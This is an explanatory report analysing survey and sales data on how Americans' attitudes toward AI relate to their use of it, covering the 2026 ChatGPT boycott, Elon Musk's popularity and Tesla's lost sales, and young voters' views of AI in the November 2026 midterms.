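The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,320 adults from a probability panel in June and July 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) divides them by how often they had used AI in the past month. "Light" users had used it a few times at most, and "heavy" users many times or almost every day.

| Expected effect of AI over ten years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
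|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for the US | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Negative for the US | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Negative for education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were about half as likely as non-users to expect AI to harm the country, but just as likely to expect it to harm jobs and privacy. Among people of the same age, heavy users might well be less worried about jobs than non-users, because under-30s use AI more than people 65 and over and are also more pessimistic about jobs (69% against 50%).

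Even so, disliking AI doesn't stop most young adults from using it. In this survey, 85% of under-30s had used or interacted with AI in the past month, and 47% expected it to harm the country. Even if the other 15% were all pessimists, 32% of the age group would be pessimists who had used or interacted with AI, which is at least two thirds of all young pessimists. These figures are approximate because only 213 people under 30 took part, and "interacted with" covers more than using a chatbot.

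Other surveys also found that people who like AI tend to use it more. Gallup found far more excitement among Gen Z's daily users than among those who never use AI. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) describes the most frequent users as highly positive but few in number. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025), a study of computing students, found a correlation of 0.45 between how much the high-school students used AI for text and how excited they were about it. That correlation is moderate, so many students could still be reluctant users or enthusiasts who rarely use AI.

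*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) points out that a survey taken at one time can't show whether people use AI because they like it or like it because they use it.

Non-users' explanations suggest that attitudes keep some people from using chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026), 83% of non-users of all ages gave lack of interest as a reason, 79% mentioned worries about their personal information and 76% said they didn't trust chatbots to be accurate. Only 5% thought they were very or extremely likely to use one within a year. However, Pew supplied the reasons, and someone who has never bothered to try a chatbot can easily agree that privacy is a concern. These non-users are also disproportionately old.

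### Following the same people over time

Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in February and March and again that summer. The share who said they had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who reported heavy use fell from 38% to 34%. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country hardly changed, going from 42% to 39%. So use can fall even when opinion has not become more negative overall.

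Summer holidays can't explain all of the drop in AI use, because non-use rose from 25% to 34% among people 65 and over. Among under-30s, heavy use fell from 43% to 37%, which is well within the margin of error for such a small group.

Between the two surveys, the share expecting harm rose from 46% to 54% among non-users and fell from 47% to 40% among light users. This may be because pessimistic light users stopped using AI, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

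A smaller study found that people grew more dependent on AI while becoming more indifferent to it. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed the same 114 adults in June and August 2024 and again in August 2025. Between the first and last surveys, average dependence on AI rose from 6.0 to 6.9 on a scale from 5 to 20. On a five-point scale, positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and negative attitudes fell from 3.45 to 3.17.

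The averages don't show whether the people who grew more dependent were the same people who became less positive about AI. The sample is also unusual, because all 114 people had taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024. The experiment required 69 of them to talk to a chatbot every day about topics like stress and personal struggles.

Conjointly's *Americans are using AI, but they still don’t trust it* reports a similar pattern in the wider public. Frequent use of ChatGPT rose from 11% in June 2023 to 23% in December 2025, while support for halting AI's development showed no sign of weakening. In Gallup's surveys, Gen Z's weekly use of AI held steady as its feelings about AI worsened.

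Some accounts of Gallup's results confuse differences between people with changes over time. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Gen Z turning its back on AI isn’t irrational* that the more young people engage with AI, "the worse they feel about it", citing a larger fall in excitement among daily users than among non-users. But daily users were still far more excited than non-users, whose excitement had less room to fall because it started much lower.

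Surveys that ask about both AI use and attitudes often enough could show which changes first. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues describe one such project in *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*. It surveyed Americans six times between September 2024 and July 2025, and some of the analysis was still in progress in early 2026.

### From attitude to intention to behaviour

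Changing people's intentions changes their behaviour by less. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions moved by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. If half of a group intends to use a product and half does use it, and both intention and use follow a normal curve, drops of these sizes would cut the share who intend to use it from 50% to about 25% and the share who use it from 50% to about 36%.

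Webb and Sheeran also found that intentions affect behaviour less when people have little control over it, when others may react to it and when it can become a habit. All three conditions can apply when a student or office worker uses a chatbot, so attitudes may affect AI use less than they affected behaviour in the average experiment.

Researchers who study workplace software use a related theory, the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis developed in the 1980s. It predicts use from two beliefs, that a tool is useful and that it is easy to use. In a simplified form:

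attitude = *a* × usefulness + *b* × ease

intention = *c* × attitude + *d* × usefulness

Usefulness appears in both lines. People may intend to use a tool because they enjoy it, but also because it will help them do their job, whether or not they enjoy it. For instance, if *c* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.6, a one-point fall in attitude and a half-point rise in usefulness leave intention unchanged.

In 1989, Davis, Richard Bagozzi and Paul Warshaw tested the model on 107 business students who had just been introduced to a word processor. The students' intentions to use the program correlated 0.35 with their use of it 14 weeks later. Perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in intentions, and only part of its influence came through attitude.

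Recent research on AI gives attitudes a larger role. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract that pools 40 studies, reports that usefulness affected people's intention to use AI indirectly, through trust and attitudes. If so, distrust should reduce use. But the finding is about intention, and Webb and Sheeran's work suggests that behaviour will change less than intention does.

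Pew's results fit the older model fairly well. Thirty percent of all adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it, or about 61% and 10% of chatbot users. Under-30s also find chatbots easiest to use, with 31% very or extremely confident that they can use them, compared with 6% of people 65 and over. A person can find chatbots useful and easy to use and still think AI is bad for society. The model could also explain why Gen Z's use levelled off. Fewer of them told Gallup in 2026 that AI could help them work faster, and under the model, a drop in perceived usefulness should affect use more than a drop in excitement.

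### Why people use tools they dislike

Work is the clearest source of pressure to use AI. According to the *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, the share of Americans who never use AI professionally fell from 58% in April 2025 to 45% that November, while the share who use it daily rose from 15% to 23%. NORC links the growth to employers introducing AI tools. Employees can use an assistant that their company adds to its office software even if they don't like AI. In Pew's survey, 41% of employed under-30s used chatbots for tasks at work.

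Formal requirements explain less of young people's AI use at school. Lichtenberg cites a Gallup finding that 42% of college students say their school discourages AI and another 11% say it bans AI. Pupils' expectations of the future may matter more. Axios reported that 52% of Gen Z pupils think they will have to know how to use AI for college or other classes after high school, up from 47% in 2025. Gallup's Zach Hrynowski described young people's steady use as "reticent acceptance that this technology is here to stay".

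Competition with classmates can keep students using a product they would rather nobody had. If grades depend on rank, a student who gives up chatbots falls behind unless classmates give them up too. In an experiment published in 2023 as *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok while their peers stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. The students' TikTok use alone would not have revealed this preference. The effect may be weaker for chatbots, because people can benefit from them even if nobody else uses them.

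Chatbots are also free to try, so they can be worth using even for people who don't like them much. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million subscribers in February 2026, according to 9to5Mac, so about one user in 18 paid. The Center for Social Informatics at the University of Ljubljana found in May 2026 that 24% of monthly users in Slovenia used paid tools.

Some AI is hard to avoid altogether. In Pew's February survey, 72% of under-30s said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, more than said they use chatbots. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025), in *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, examined a month of respondents' actual browsing rather than their recollections and found that around six in ten had visited a search page with such a summary.

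Distrust may affect what people use AI for more than whether they use it. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 60% of Americans had used AI to look up an answer, but 50% said they wouldn't consider asking it for advice on a personal matter and 69% wouldn't consider it for companionship. Similarly, in Pew's survey, 54% of under-30s use chatbots to search for information, while 20% use them for emotional support and 15% to get news.

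### The campaign to leave ChatGPT

In early 2026, some users did act on their objections to an AI company. On Friday 27 February, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, worth $200 million according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026). Some social media users urged people to abandon ChatGPT, and by Saturday Claude was the most downloaded app in the US, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

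The most quoted figure comes from the app-data company Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US users removed ChatGPT from their phones 295% more often on that Saturday than on the day before. That is almost four times as many removals, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many people deleted the app. If one user in 10,000 deletes it on an ordinary day, about four in 10,000 did so that Saturday.

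The organisers of the QuitGPT campaign estimated that 200,000 to 700,000 people took part, but Gadget Review's *Anthropic’s Claude Hits #1 as ChatGPT Boycott Claims First Major Tech Scalp* noted that this is hard to verify. Even 700,000 people would be less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. If all 700,000 had been subscribers, OpenAI would have lost about 1.4% of its subscriptions.

Claude's rise had other causes too. Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl, and 9to5Mac reported that Claude first entered the App Store's top ten on 13 February, two weeks before the dispute. Claude must have fallen out of the top 20 by 22 February, because Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026) reported that it had climbed more than 20 places since that date. The article also cites a warning from the data company Similarweb that politics might not be the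 only reason for the surge.

ChatGPT was back at number one by 9 March, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026). At its peak, Claude had about a million downloads a day, roughly half ChatGPT's average of about two million a day in the previous month. The digest called Claude's peak thin, but it was comparing a daily figure with ChatGPT's monthly total of 55 million.

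Daily use is a better measure of whether people stayed, and the two companies' results differ on it. ChatGPT's losses in March mostly continued an existing trend. In Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), ChatGPT's share of daily users among the leading US chatbot apps fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, or 2.5 points a month. At that rate it would have reached 39.5% in March. Apptopia's next monthly brief put it at 38.7%, so the boycott may have lowered ChatGPT's share by about one extra point. Claude's daily users, by contrast, grew by 167% in March alone, which Apptopia's Tom Grant likened to "a step function, not a trend line". Claude has fewer users than ChatGPT, so gaining even a small share of ChatGPT's users would increase its total by a large percentage.

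These app figures don't include users' ages, so they can't show that young adults led the campaign. The polls allow only a rough comparison of use before and after the dispute. Pew, whose interviews ended four days before it, found that 10% of under-30s used Claude and 61% used ChatGPT. In the Axios poll that summer, 20% of people aged 18 to 34 had used Claude in the past month and 61% had used ChatGPT. Gemini use had also risen, although no boycott favoured it. Allowing for differences between the polls, young adults seem to have added other chatbots more than they dropped ChatGPT. The Axios shares for the three products add up to 129%, so at least one respondent in seven had used more than one of them.

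Trust in executives doesn't explain the switching well either. Before the boycott, Gemini gained the most from ChatGPT's decline, with its share of daily US users about doubling to 25%. Yet in August, young adults trusted both Pichai and Amodei less than Altman. People who moved from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini may have punished OpenAI, but they didn't use less AI. Leaving ChatGPT also cost most people nothing, unlike boycotting Tesla, so it is a weak test of how strongly they felt.

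### The 44% who "sabotage" AI at work

Lichtenberg repeats a more dramatic claim from an earlier Fortune article, that 44% of Gen Z workers admit to "actively sabotaging" their company's introduction of AI, compared with 29% of all workers. Lichtenberg's article does not name the survey's sponsor or give the question, the number of respondents or the countries covered. If the survey included 200 Gen Z workers, for example, the margin of error for their figure would be at least seven points.

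The wording matters most, because "sabotage" could mean anything from corrupting data to ignoring a new tool. A year earlier, a survey commissioned by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, had a similar result. In that survey, 41% of millennial and Gen Z employees admitted to sabotage, and the examples of sabotage included refusing to use AI tools. By that definition, many people who just carry on working as before would count as saboteurs. Most employed under-30s in Pew's survey didn't use chatbots for work at all, and some of them presumably had employers who wanted them to.

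Young workers also break rules by using AI, like the one in six in the Gallup and Wharton survey who had used a forbidden tool at work. The sabotage survey's question and sample are not yet known, so the 44% is better read as a sign that many young workers resist their employers' plans for AI than as a count of people who damage those plans.

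## Elon Musk's ratings and Tesla's sales

Elon Musk is the best-documented case of an AI executive whose unpopularity seems to have changed what people buy. Four Yale economists estimated in 2025 that Musk's political activity had reduced Tesla's US sales by at least a million cars over two and a half years. There is strong evidence that some buyers turned away from Tesla, but the estimate of how many relies on assumptions that give an implausible result for California.

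### From broad approval to a party divide

When Musk offered to buy Twitter, now called X, in April 2022, nearly half of Americans viewed him favourably and a quarter unfavourably, according to a series of polls published by The Dispatch that all used the same answer choices.

| Date | Favourable | Unfavourable | No opinion or never heard of him | Net, Republicans | Net, independents | Net, Democrats |
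|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2022 | 46% | 26% | 29% | +52 | +12 | −6 |
| Oct 2022 | 41% | 35% | 24% | +35 | +12 | −23 |
| Jan 2023 | 41% | 40% | 19% | +46 | +5 | −45 |
| Nov 2024 | 46% | 43% | 12% | +68 | 0 | −60 |
| Feb 2025 | 43% | 50% | 7% | +59 | −18 | −69 |

The overall share of people with a favourable view of Musk fell by only three points in almost three years, because it rose among Republicans (from 63% to 75%) while it fell among Democrats (from 31% to 13%). The unfavourable share nearly doubled as people without an opinion formed one. Among Democrats, the share with a very unfavourable view rose from 12% to 68%.

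Much of the Democratic shift against Musk came before his purchase of Twitter closed in October 2022. The share of Democrats with an unfavourable view of him rose from 37% to 51% between April and May that year. Musk later gave about $300 million to Republican candidates in the 2024 election and led the Trump administration's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency.

Musk's ratings didn't fall steadily in every series. YouGov found that his favourable rating rose from 40% in December 2022 to 53% in May 2023, mostly because of Democrats. By February 2025, it had fallen back to 43%.

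Five pollsters have asked about Musk more than once since the start of 2025. The earlier Gallup figures come from Gallup's *Trump Presidency* (2025) and the later ones from The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Is Officially the Most Unpopular Public Figure in America* (2025). The other new figures come from AP-NORC's *Most say Musk has too much influence* (2025), Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026) and Napolitan News Service (2026). Napolitan surveys registered voters.

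| Pollster | Earlier poll | Favourable / unfavourable | Later poll | Favourable / unfavourable | Change in net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Jan 2025 | 43% / 47% | Jul 2025 | 33% / 61% | −24 |
| YouGov | Feb 2025 | 43% / 49% | Nov 2025 | 35% / 53% | −12 |
| AP-NORC | Jan 2025 | 36% / 52% | Apr 2025 | 33% / 57% | −8 |
| Pew Research Center | Jan–Feb 2025 | 42% / 54% | Jan 2026 | 38% / 58% | −8 |
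| Napolitan News Service | Feb 2025 | 44% / 47% | Jun 2026 | 42% / 48% | −3 |

Gallup's widely reported July poll showed a 24-point fall in Musk's rating, twice the next largest fall. Gallup interviewed people a month after Musk's public quarrel with Trump, which may have reduced his support among Republicans. The Hill's *Musk favorability among Republicans drops after Trump feud* reported that his net rating among Republicans in YouGov's polling fell from +59 to +39 in a week. But AP-NORC's *Many hold unfavorable impressions of Musk and Tesla* (2025) found that 57% of the public viewed him unfavourably during the quarrel, the same as in April.

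An average of many polls is a better guide to the size of the decline. In Silver Bulletin's *How popular is Elon Musk?* (2026), Musk's net rating fell from −7.9 to −18.6 in the year to March 2026, though two successive polls in the average had it at −6 and −27. The added dislike was also fairly mild. In Pew's surveys, the "very unfavourable" share went from 36% to 35%, while the "mostly unfavourable" share rose from 18% to 23%.

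Young adults are among the groups that view Musk most negatively. In Gallup's January 2025 poll, 34% of people aged 18 to 34 viewed him favourably and 57% unfavourably, compared with 48% and 44% of those aged 35 to 54. The age gap comes from differences among Republicans. Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 47% of Republicans under 30 viewed Musk unfavourably, compared with 23% of those aged 30 to 49 and 16% of those 50 and over. Democrats' favourable ratings of him didn't differ by age.

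### How difference-in-differences works

Tesla's US sales levelled off after mid-2022, while sales of hybrids and other electric cars kept growing. Musk's politics are one possible reason. Other possible reasons are that Tesla had few new models, other carmakers were launching electric cars, and many of the most eager early buyers already owned a Tesla.

Difference-in-differences is a method for separating one cause from others that affect everybody. Researchers take the change in a group that an event should affect strongly and subtract the change in a group that it should affect little. Here is an invented example, in monthly Tesla sales per 10,000 vehicles:

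| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic county | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Republican county | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Difference | 7 | 4 | −3 |

Sales fell from 10 to 9 in the Democratic county and rose by two in the Republican county. If sales in the Democratic county would otherwise also have risen by two, to 12, the event reduced them by three.

An ageing model range or a national tax credit does not affect the result of this calculation if it changes sales by the same number in both counties. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. They cannot observe what would have happened without the event, so they usually check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before it.

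### The estimate of a million lost sales

Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to new registrations in US counties in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Their data run from March 2020, when Tesla's Model Y reached the market, to April 2025. They ranked counties by the Democratic share of the vote, averaged over the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, and split the period at October 2022.

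The check for parallel trends failed because Tesla's sales were already rising faster in Democratic counties before October 2022. The gap in monthly sales between a hypothetical all-Democratic county and an all-Republican one was widening by 0.147 cars per 10,000 vehicles each month. Afterwards, it narrowed by 0.048 a month. The reversal suggests that something turned Democrats away from Tesla, but a simple before-and-after comparison can't show how many sales Tesla lost as a result.

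The economists first assumed that the old trend would have continued in a straight line. On that basis, the monthly shortfall in the all-Democratic county grew by 0.195 cars each month (0.147 + 0.048). Over 30 months it adds up to:

0.195 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 91 cars per 10,000 vehicles

American households own roughly 230 million vehicles, and about half of voters are Democrats. Multiplying 91 by 23,000 and then by one half gives about 1.05 million lost sales, close to the paper's more detailed estimate of 1.02 million.

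Their second method, a triple difference, subtracts sales of other electric and hybrid cars from Tesla's in each county before comparing counties, so a growing Democratic taste for electric cars of every make would cancel out. A buyer who switches from Tesla to a rival changes this gap by two cars, because Tesla loses a sale and the rival gains one, so they halved the result. Halving assumes that everyone who gave up on a Tesla bought another electric or hybrid car. The straight-line results supported that assumption, with rivals gaining 0.191 cars for every 0.195 that Tesla lost.

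| October 2022 to April 2025 | Straight-line method | Triple difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla sales lost | 1.02 million | 1.26 million |
| Loss as a share of Tesla's actual sales | 67% | 83% |
| Sales gained by rivals | 1.00 million | 1.26 million |
| Gain as a share of rivals' actual sales | 17% | 22% |

The loss is 40% to 45% of the sales Tesla would otherwise have made. The estimated effect grew over time, and by early 2025 Tesla would have been selling about two and a half times as many cars a month without it.

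Both methods measure only the difference between the parties, so the economists had to assume that Musk's politics had no effect on Republican buyers. They tested this assumption with a YouGov poll from March 2025. Among Republican voters, 3% said Musk was at least part of the reason they owned or would consider a Tesla, and 7% said he was a reason they didn't or wouldn't. Among Democratic voters, the figures were 2% and 71%. Depending on how they treated these answers, the main estimate was up to 8% too low or 5% too high. The 71% includes people who would never have bought a Tesla, so it doesn't measure lost sales.

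### Competition and other explanations

Competition is harder to rule out with this method than it seems, because Tesla had more customers to lose in Democratic counties. If new rival models took a fifth of Tesla's sales everywhere, the Democratic county in the invented example would lose two of its ten sales and the Republican county would lose 0.6 of its three. Difference-in-differences would show a loss of 1.4 sales, even though politics played no part. The triple difference wouldn't remove the error, because rivals would gain exactly what Tesla lost.

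Two patterns in the data favour the political explanation. Tesla's sales kept rising slowly in the most Republican counties, where better rival cars or an ageing Tesla range should also have slowed them. The estimated loss also seems to have accelerated in late 2024, when Musk became closely tied to Trump. Surveys support the political explanation too. Gillingham and colleagues cite Flores and colleagues, who found in three surveys between May 2024 and March 2025 that Musk's public image made liberals less willing to buy a Tesla without making conservatives more willing.

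The California result suggests that the straight-line method exaggerates the loss. Gillingham and colleagues calculated that without Musk's politics, Californians would have bought about 139,700 more zero-emission vehicles in the first quarter of 2025. The state counted about 96,000 such sales that quarter, or 23% of its new-car market. Adding 139,700 would have raised the share to about 56%, which is hard to believe. The method assumes that sales would have kept growing in a straight line, but early growth in a new product rarely does. The national estimate relies on the same assumption. The triple difference does not, but its estimate can still include sales lost to competition rather than politics. The true national loss may therefore be well below a million.

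The federal tax credit for electric cars ended in September 2025, after the study's data stop, which complicates any attempt to extend the study. Tesla delivered a record 497,000 cars worldwide in the third quarter, as American buyers rushed to beat the deadline, and 418,000 in the fourth. It delivered 1.64 million in all of 2025, down 9% from 2024. Those figures also reflect competition in China and Europe, so they can't show whether Musk's effect on American buyers grew or faded.

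### Why Facebook and X kept most of their users

Several conditions probably helped turn dislike of Musk into lost sales for Tesla. His name recognition was 99% in a survey by Morning Consult (2025). His politics offended one party in particular, whose voters were Tesla's main customers. Other people also see what car someone drives, and some owners put stickers on their Teslas saying they had bought them before they knew what Musk was like. Finally, buyers could get similar electric cars from other companies.

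Mark Zuckerberg's case shows that a leader's fame and unpopularity aren't enough to drive customers away. In Pew's early 2025 survey, 60% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats viewed him unfavourably, and he was more widely disliked than Musk. Yet Meta reported that 3.58 billion people a day used at least one of its apps in December 2025, 7% more than a year earlier. Most of them live outside the United States, but Americans haven't stopped using the apps either. Pew found that 71% of US adults used Facebook in 2025 and 50% used Instagram, compared with 69% and 40% in 2021, although changes in its survey method make the comparison approximate.

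Meta differs from Tesla in several ways. Democrats and Republicans both dislike Zuckerberg, people mostly use his apps in private, and someone who leaves Facebook can't take their friends along. X is a more useful comparison because it is also Musk's company, and its users had the same political reasons to object to him.

The share of Democrats who viewed Twitter favourably fell from 47% in December 2021 to 33% in November 2022, according to Morning Consult's *Twitter Is Gaining Trust With Republicans, but Losing It With Democrats* (2023). The share who used Twitter fell less, from 38% to 33% after Musk took over, or by about one user in eight, according to the COVID States Project's *Twitter, Social Media, and Elon Musk*. *The "Non-Musk Effect" at Twitter* (2023) found that fewer than 4% of entrepreneurs in seven countries changed how often they tweeted in response to news of the takeover.

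Many Democrats kept using X while objecting to how it had changed. In 2023, 68% of Democratic users called inaccurate or misleading information on X a major problem, compared with 37% of Republican users, and the gap had grown to nearly 50 points by 2025, according to Pew Research Center (2025). Overall use fell only slightly, from 23% of US adults in 2021, when the site was called Twitter, to 21% in 2025.

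The contrast between Tesla and X is partly due to how each was measured. The Tesla study counts new sales, which can drop immediately, while surveys of X count everyone who still uses it. Most people who already owned a Tesla presumably kept driving it. The fairest comparison would be between new Tesla sales and new X accounts.

Grok, Musk's chatbot, should be more vulnerable than X to a backlash against him because people can easily switch to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Its user figures don't allow a good test of this. In January 2026, xAI reported about 600 million monthly users for X and Grok combined, including people who only read posts. Few voters have heard of xAI, so some Grok users may not know that it is Musk's.

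SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, shows that a firm can also be more popular than its owner. Reuters' *On brink of IPO, Musk's SpaceX already a household name* (2026) reported that 84% of Americans were familiar with the company. Napolitan News Service's *Space X IPO to Launch This Week* (2026) found that 56% of voters viewed it favourably, including 39% of Democrats. A week later, the same pollster put Musk's own favourability at 42%. Few of these voters are potential customers for SpaceX's rocket launches.

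### Altman, Amodei and young buyers

Altman and Amodei sell chatbots, which are easier to replace than cars. Switching takes minutes and is often free, as the campaign against ChatGPT showed. The other conditions are weaker for them. In Verasight's April 2026 poll, far fewer adults were familiar with Altman or Amodei than with Musk. Neither has become as closely identified with a political party as Musk, and a person's chatbot is less visible to others than their car. People who use AI at work may also have no say in which company supplies it.

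Altman looks more exposed than Amodei to a boycott like Tesla's, because he is better known and Republicans and Democrats already differ more in their ratings of OpenAI than of Anthropic. But even a large boycott might do little to reduce the use of AI, since people could switch to another company's product. The Yale estimates suggest that nearly all of Tesla's lost buyers still bought an electric or hybrid car.

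There is little evidence on young buyers. The Yale study's registration data don't include buyers' ages, and young adults buy relatively few new cars. If people under 35 would have made up 15% of Tesla's customers, losing all of them would explain only 15 points of a 40% to 45% shortfall, so most of the lost buyers would have to be older. The study could also miss some sales lost among young people, because its estimate assumes Republicans didn't react, and nearly half of Republicans under 30 viewed Musk unfavourably.

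## Young voters and AI in the November 2026 elections

Americans under 30 voted for Democratic House candidates by a margin of at least 35 points in November 2026. A month earlier, 64% of people that age had said that AI replacing jobs was a serious threat to their long-term financial security. Fear of AI probably explains little of the Democratic margin, because few voters ranked AI above the cost of living and about half of adults agreed with neither party on AI.

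### The Harvard Youth Poll

Harvard's Institute of Politics (IOP) has polled young Americans since 2000. For its fall 2026 poll, it surveyed 2,024 people aged 18 to 29 between 30 September and 7 October. *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) reports that the sample came from Ipsos's probability panel and had a margin of error of 2.61 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.18 points, so the implied design effect is 1.4, about the same as in Pew's polls.

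Democrats led by 63% to 26% among likely voters and by 45% to 24% among registered voters, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). The lead was wider among likely voters because half of young Democrats said they would definitely vote, compared with 34% of young Republicans and 22% of independents. The Republican figure was 46% in 2022. The margin of error on the 37-point lead is about 7.5 points.

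Among registered respondents with at least an even chance of voting, 91% said the cost of living was important to their vote and 88% said the same of government corruption. Of these likely voters, 63% described their vote as opposition to Trump, 14% described it as support for him, and 17% said he wasn't a factor.

The AI result comes from a question about threats to respondents' long-term financial security:

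| Threat | Share who call it serious |
|---|---|
| Rising prices and the cost of living | 79% |
| The power of large corporations | 68% |
| Trade wars | 68% |
| AI replacing jobs | 64% |

These four shares add up to 279%, so the average respondent called nearly three of the four threats serious. Respondents didn't have to choose between them, so the 64% shows how widespread the fear is but not how many people would base their vote on it.

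A year earlier, Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) found that 59% of 2,040 young adults saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48% for outsourcing and 31% for immigration. The increase from 59% to 64% isn't a reliable trend, because the later poll asked about long-term financial security instead of job prospects.

In the 2025 poll, 44% expected AI to take opportunities away from them and 14% expected it to create more. Forty-one percent thought it would make work less meaningful, and 14% thought it would make work more meaningful. Fifty-two percent trusted AI for school or work tasks, but only 25% trusted it for medical advice and 18% for mental health support.

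Young people were also gloomy about the country and their own prospects. Between the two polls, the share who thought the country was heading in the right direction fell from 13% to 9%, and the share who expected to be better off than their parents fell from 30% to 25%. The Harvard Crimson called the 9% a record low, but John Della Volpe, who directs the poll, told the Harvard Gazette that the share had also been 9% in spring 2024 (Boles (2026), in *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans*).

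### How young people voted

CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University, estimates that about 27% of eligible people aged 18 to 29 voted, with a margin of error of two points (*Youth Voter Turnout Second-Highest for a Midterm Election in Last 30 Years*, 2026). Its early estimate for 2022 was also 27%, and it put 2018 at 31%. It warns that estimates based on exit polls can be too high.

Two large surveys asked people how they voted. NORC's Civic Health & Elections Project covered more than 110,000 registered voters, including people who didn't vote. The other was the Voter Poll, run by the research company SSRS. The SSRS figures below come from Suzuki's *Flow of young voters between 2024 and 2026* (2026), except the subgroup figures, which come from CIRCLE's *In Shift From 2024, Young Men, White Youth, Non-College Youth* (2026). CIRCLE used early data.

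| House vote, ages 18–29 | NORC | SSRS |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 66% | 73% |
| Republican | 31% | 25% |
| Democratic margin | 35 | 48 |
| Young women voting Democratic | 70% | 77% |
| Young men voting Democratic | 59% | 65% |

The surveys' margins differ by 13 points, but both show a large shift since 2024, when young voters chose Democratic House candidates by 56% to 42%. No other age group was as Democratic in 2026. In NORC's data, 56% of voters aged 30 to 44 chose a Democrat, as did 51% of those aged 45 to 64 and 53% of those 65 and over.

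Much of the shift came from changes in who voted. Among registered young people who recalled voting for Trump in 2024, 34% didn't vote in 2026 and only 11% switched to a Democratic House candidate. Among those who recalled voting for Kamala Harris, 19% didn't vote in 2026. About a third of young Democratic voters in 2026 hadn't voted in 2024, and many of them had been too young. An explanation based on AI would therefore have to account for people not voting as well as for people switching parties.

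Suzuki also reports NORC's estimate that three quarters of registered young people didn't vote, which is hard to reconcile with CIRCLE's turnout figure of 27%. In the spring, 67% of young adults told Harvard IOP (2026) that they were registered. If a quarter of them voted, turnout was about 17%. NORC's figure relies on a model of who was likely to vote, and CIRCLE's relies on a survey of voters. CIRCLE plans to update its estimate from official voter records in spring 2027.

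Neither survey's published results show how young people who cared about AI voted. NORC asked voters to pick the three most important issues facing the country. Among young voters, 52% picked the economy and jobs, 42% health care, 27% the war in Iran, 26% immigration, 21% education and 20% climate change. CIRCLE doesn't say whether AI was on the list. If it was, no more than about a fifth of young voters picked it. Some people who feared losing work to AI may also have picked "the economy and jobs", which would hide AI's influence.

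### Why an opinion may not change a vote

Opinions about AI can change an election result only if the people who hold them vote, the candidates differ on AI, and the issue matters enough to those voters to affect their choice.

Four polls from 2026 show how much the apparent salience of AI, meaning its importance to someone compared with other issues, depends on the question asked. The first three results come from EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

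| Poll | What people said | AI or data centres | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September, 1,202 adults | AI guardrails are important | 91% | – |
| AP-NORC, October, 1,119 adults | Among the most important issues in their vote | 35% (AI) | 85% (economy) |
| Gallup, October, registered voters | Extremely important to their vote | 30% (data centre construction) | 47% (Iran) |
| Pew Research Center, July, registered voters | The one issue they most want candidates to discuss | under 4% (AI) | 29% (economic issues) |

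Almost everyone wants limits on AI, about a third say AI matters to their vote, and very few name it as their top issue. AP-NORC let respondents call any number of issues important. Pew asked people to name a single issue in their own words, so its result is closer to the share who might choose a candidate because of AI. But Pew asked in July, so its result may be out of date. None of these results is for young adults alone.

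Inflation and the economy were also the main concerns of young voters in YouGov's *Alliance for Youth Power September 2026 youth survey* (2026), which covered 3,310 voters aged 18 to 29 in battleground states. Many mentioned corruption too. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of senior congressional staff put inflation and the cost of living among the three issues that would matter most to voters overall, while 6% chose AI or data centres.

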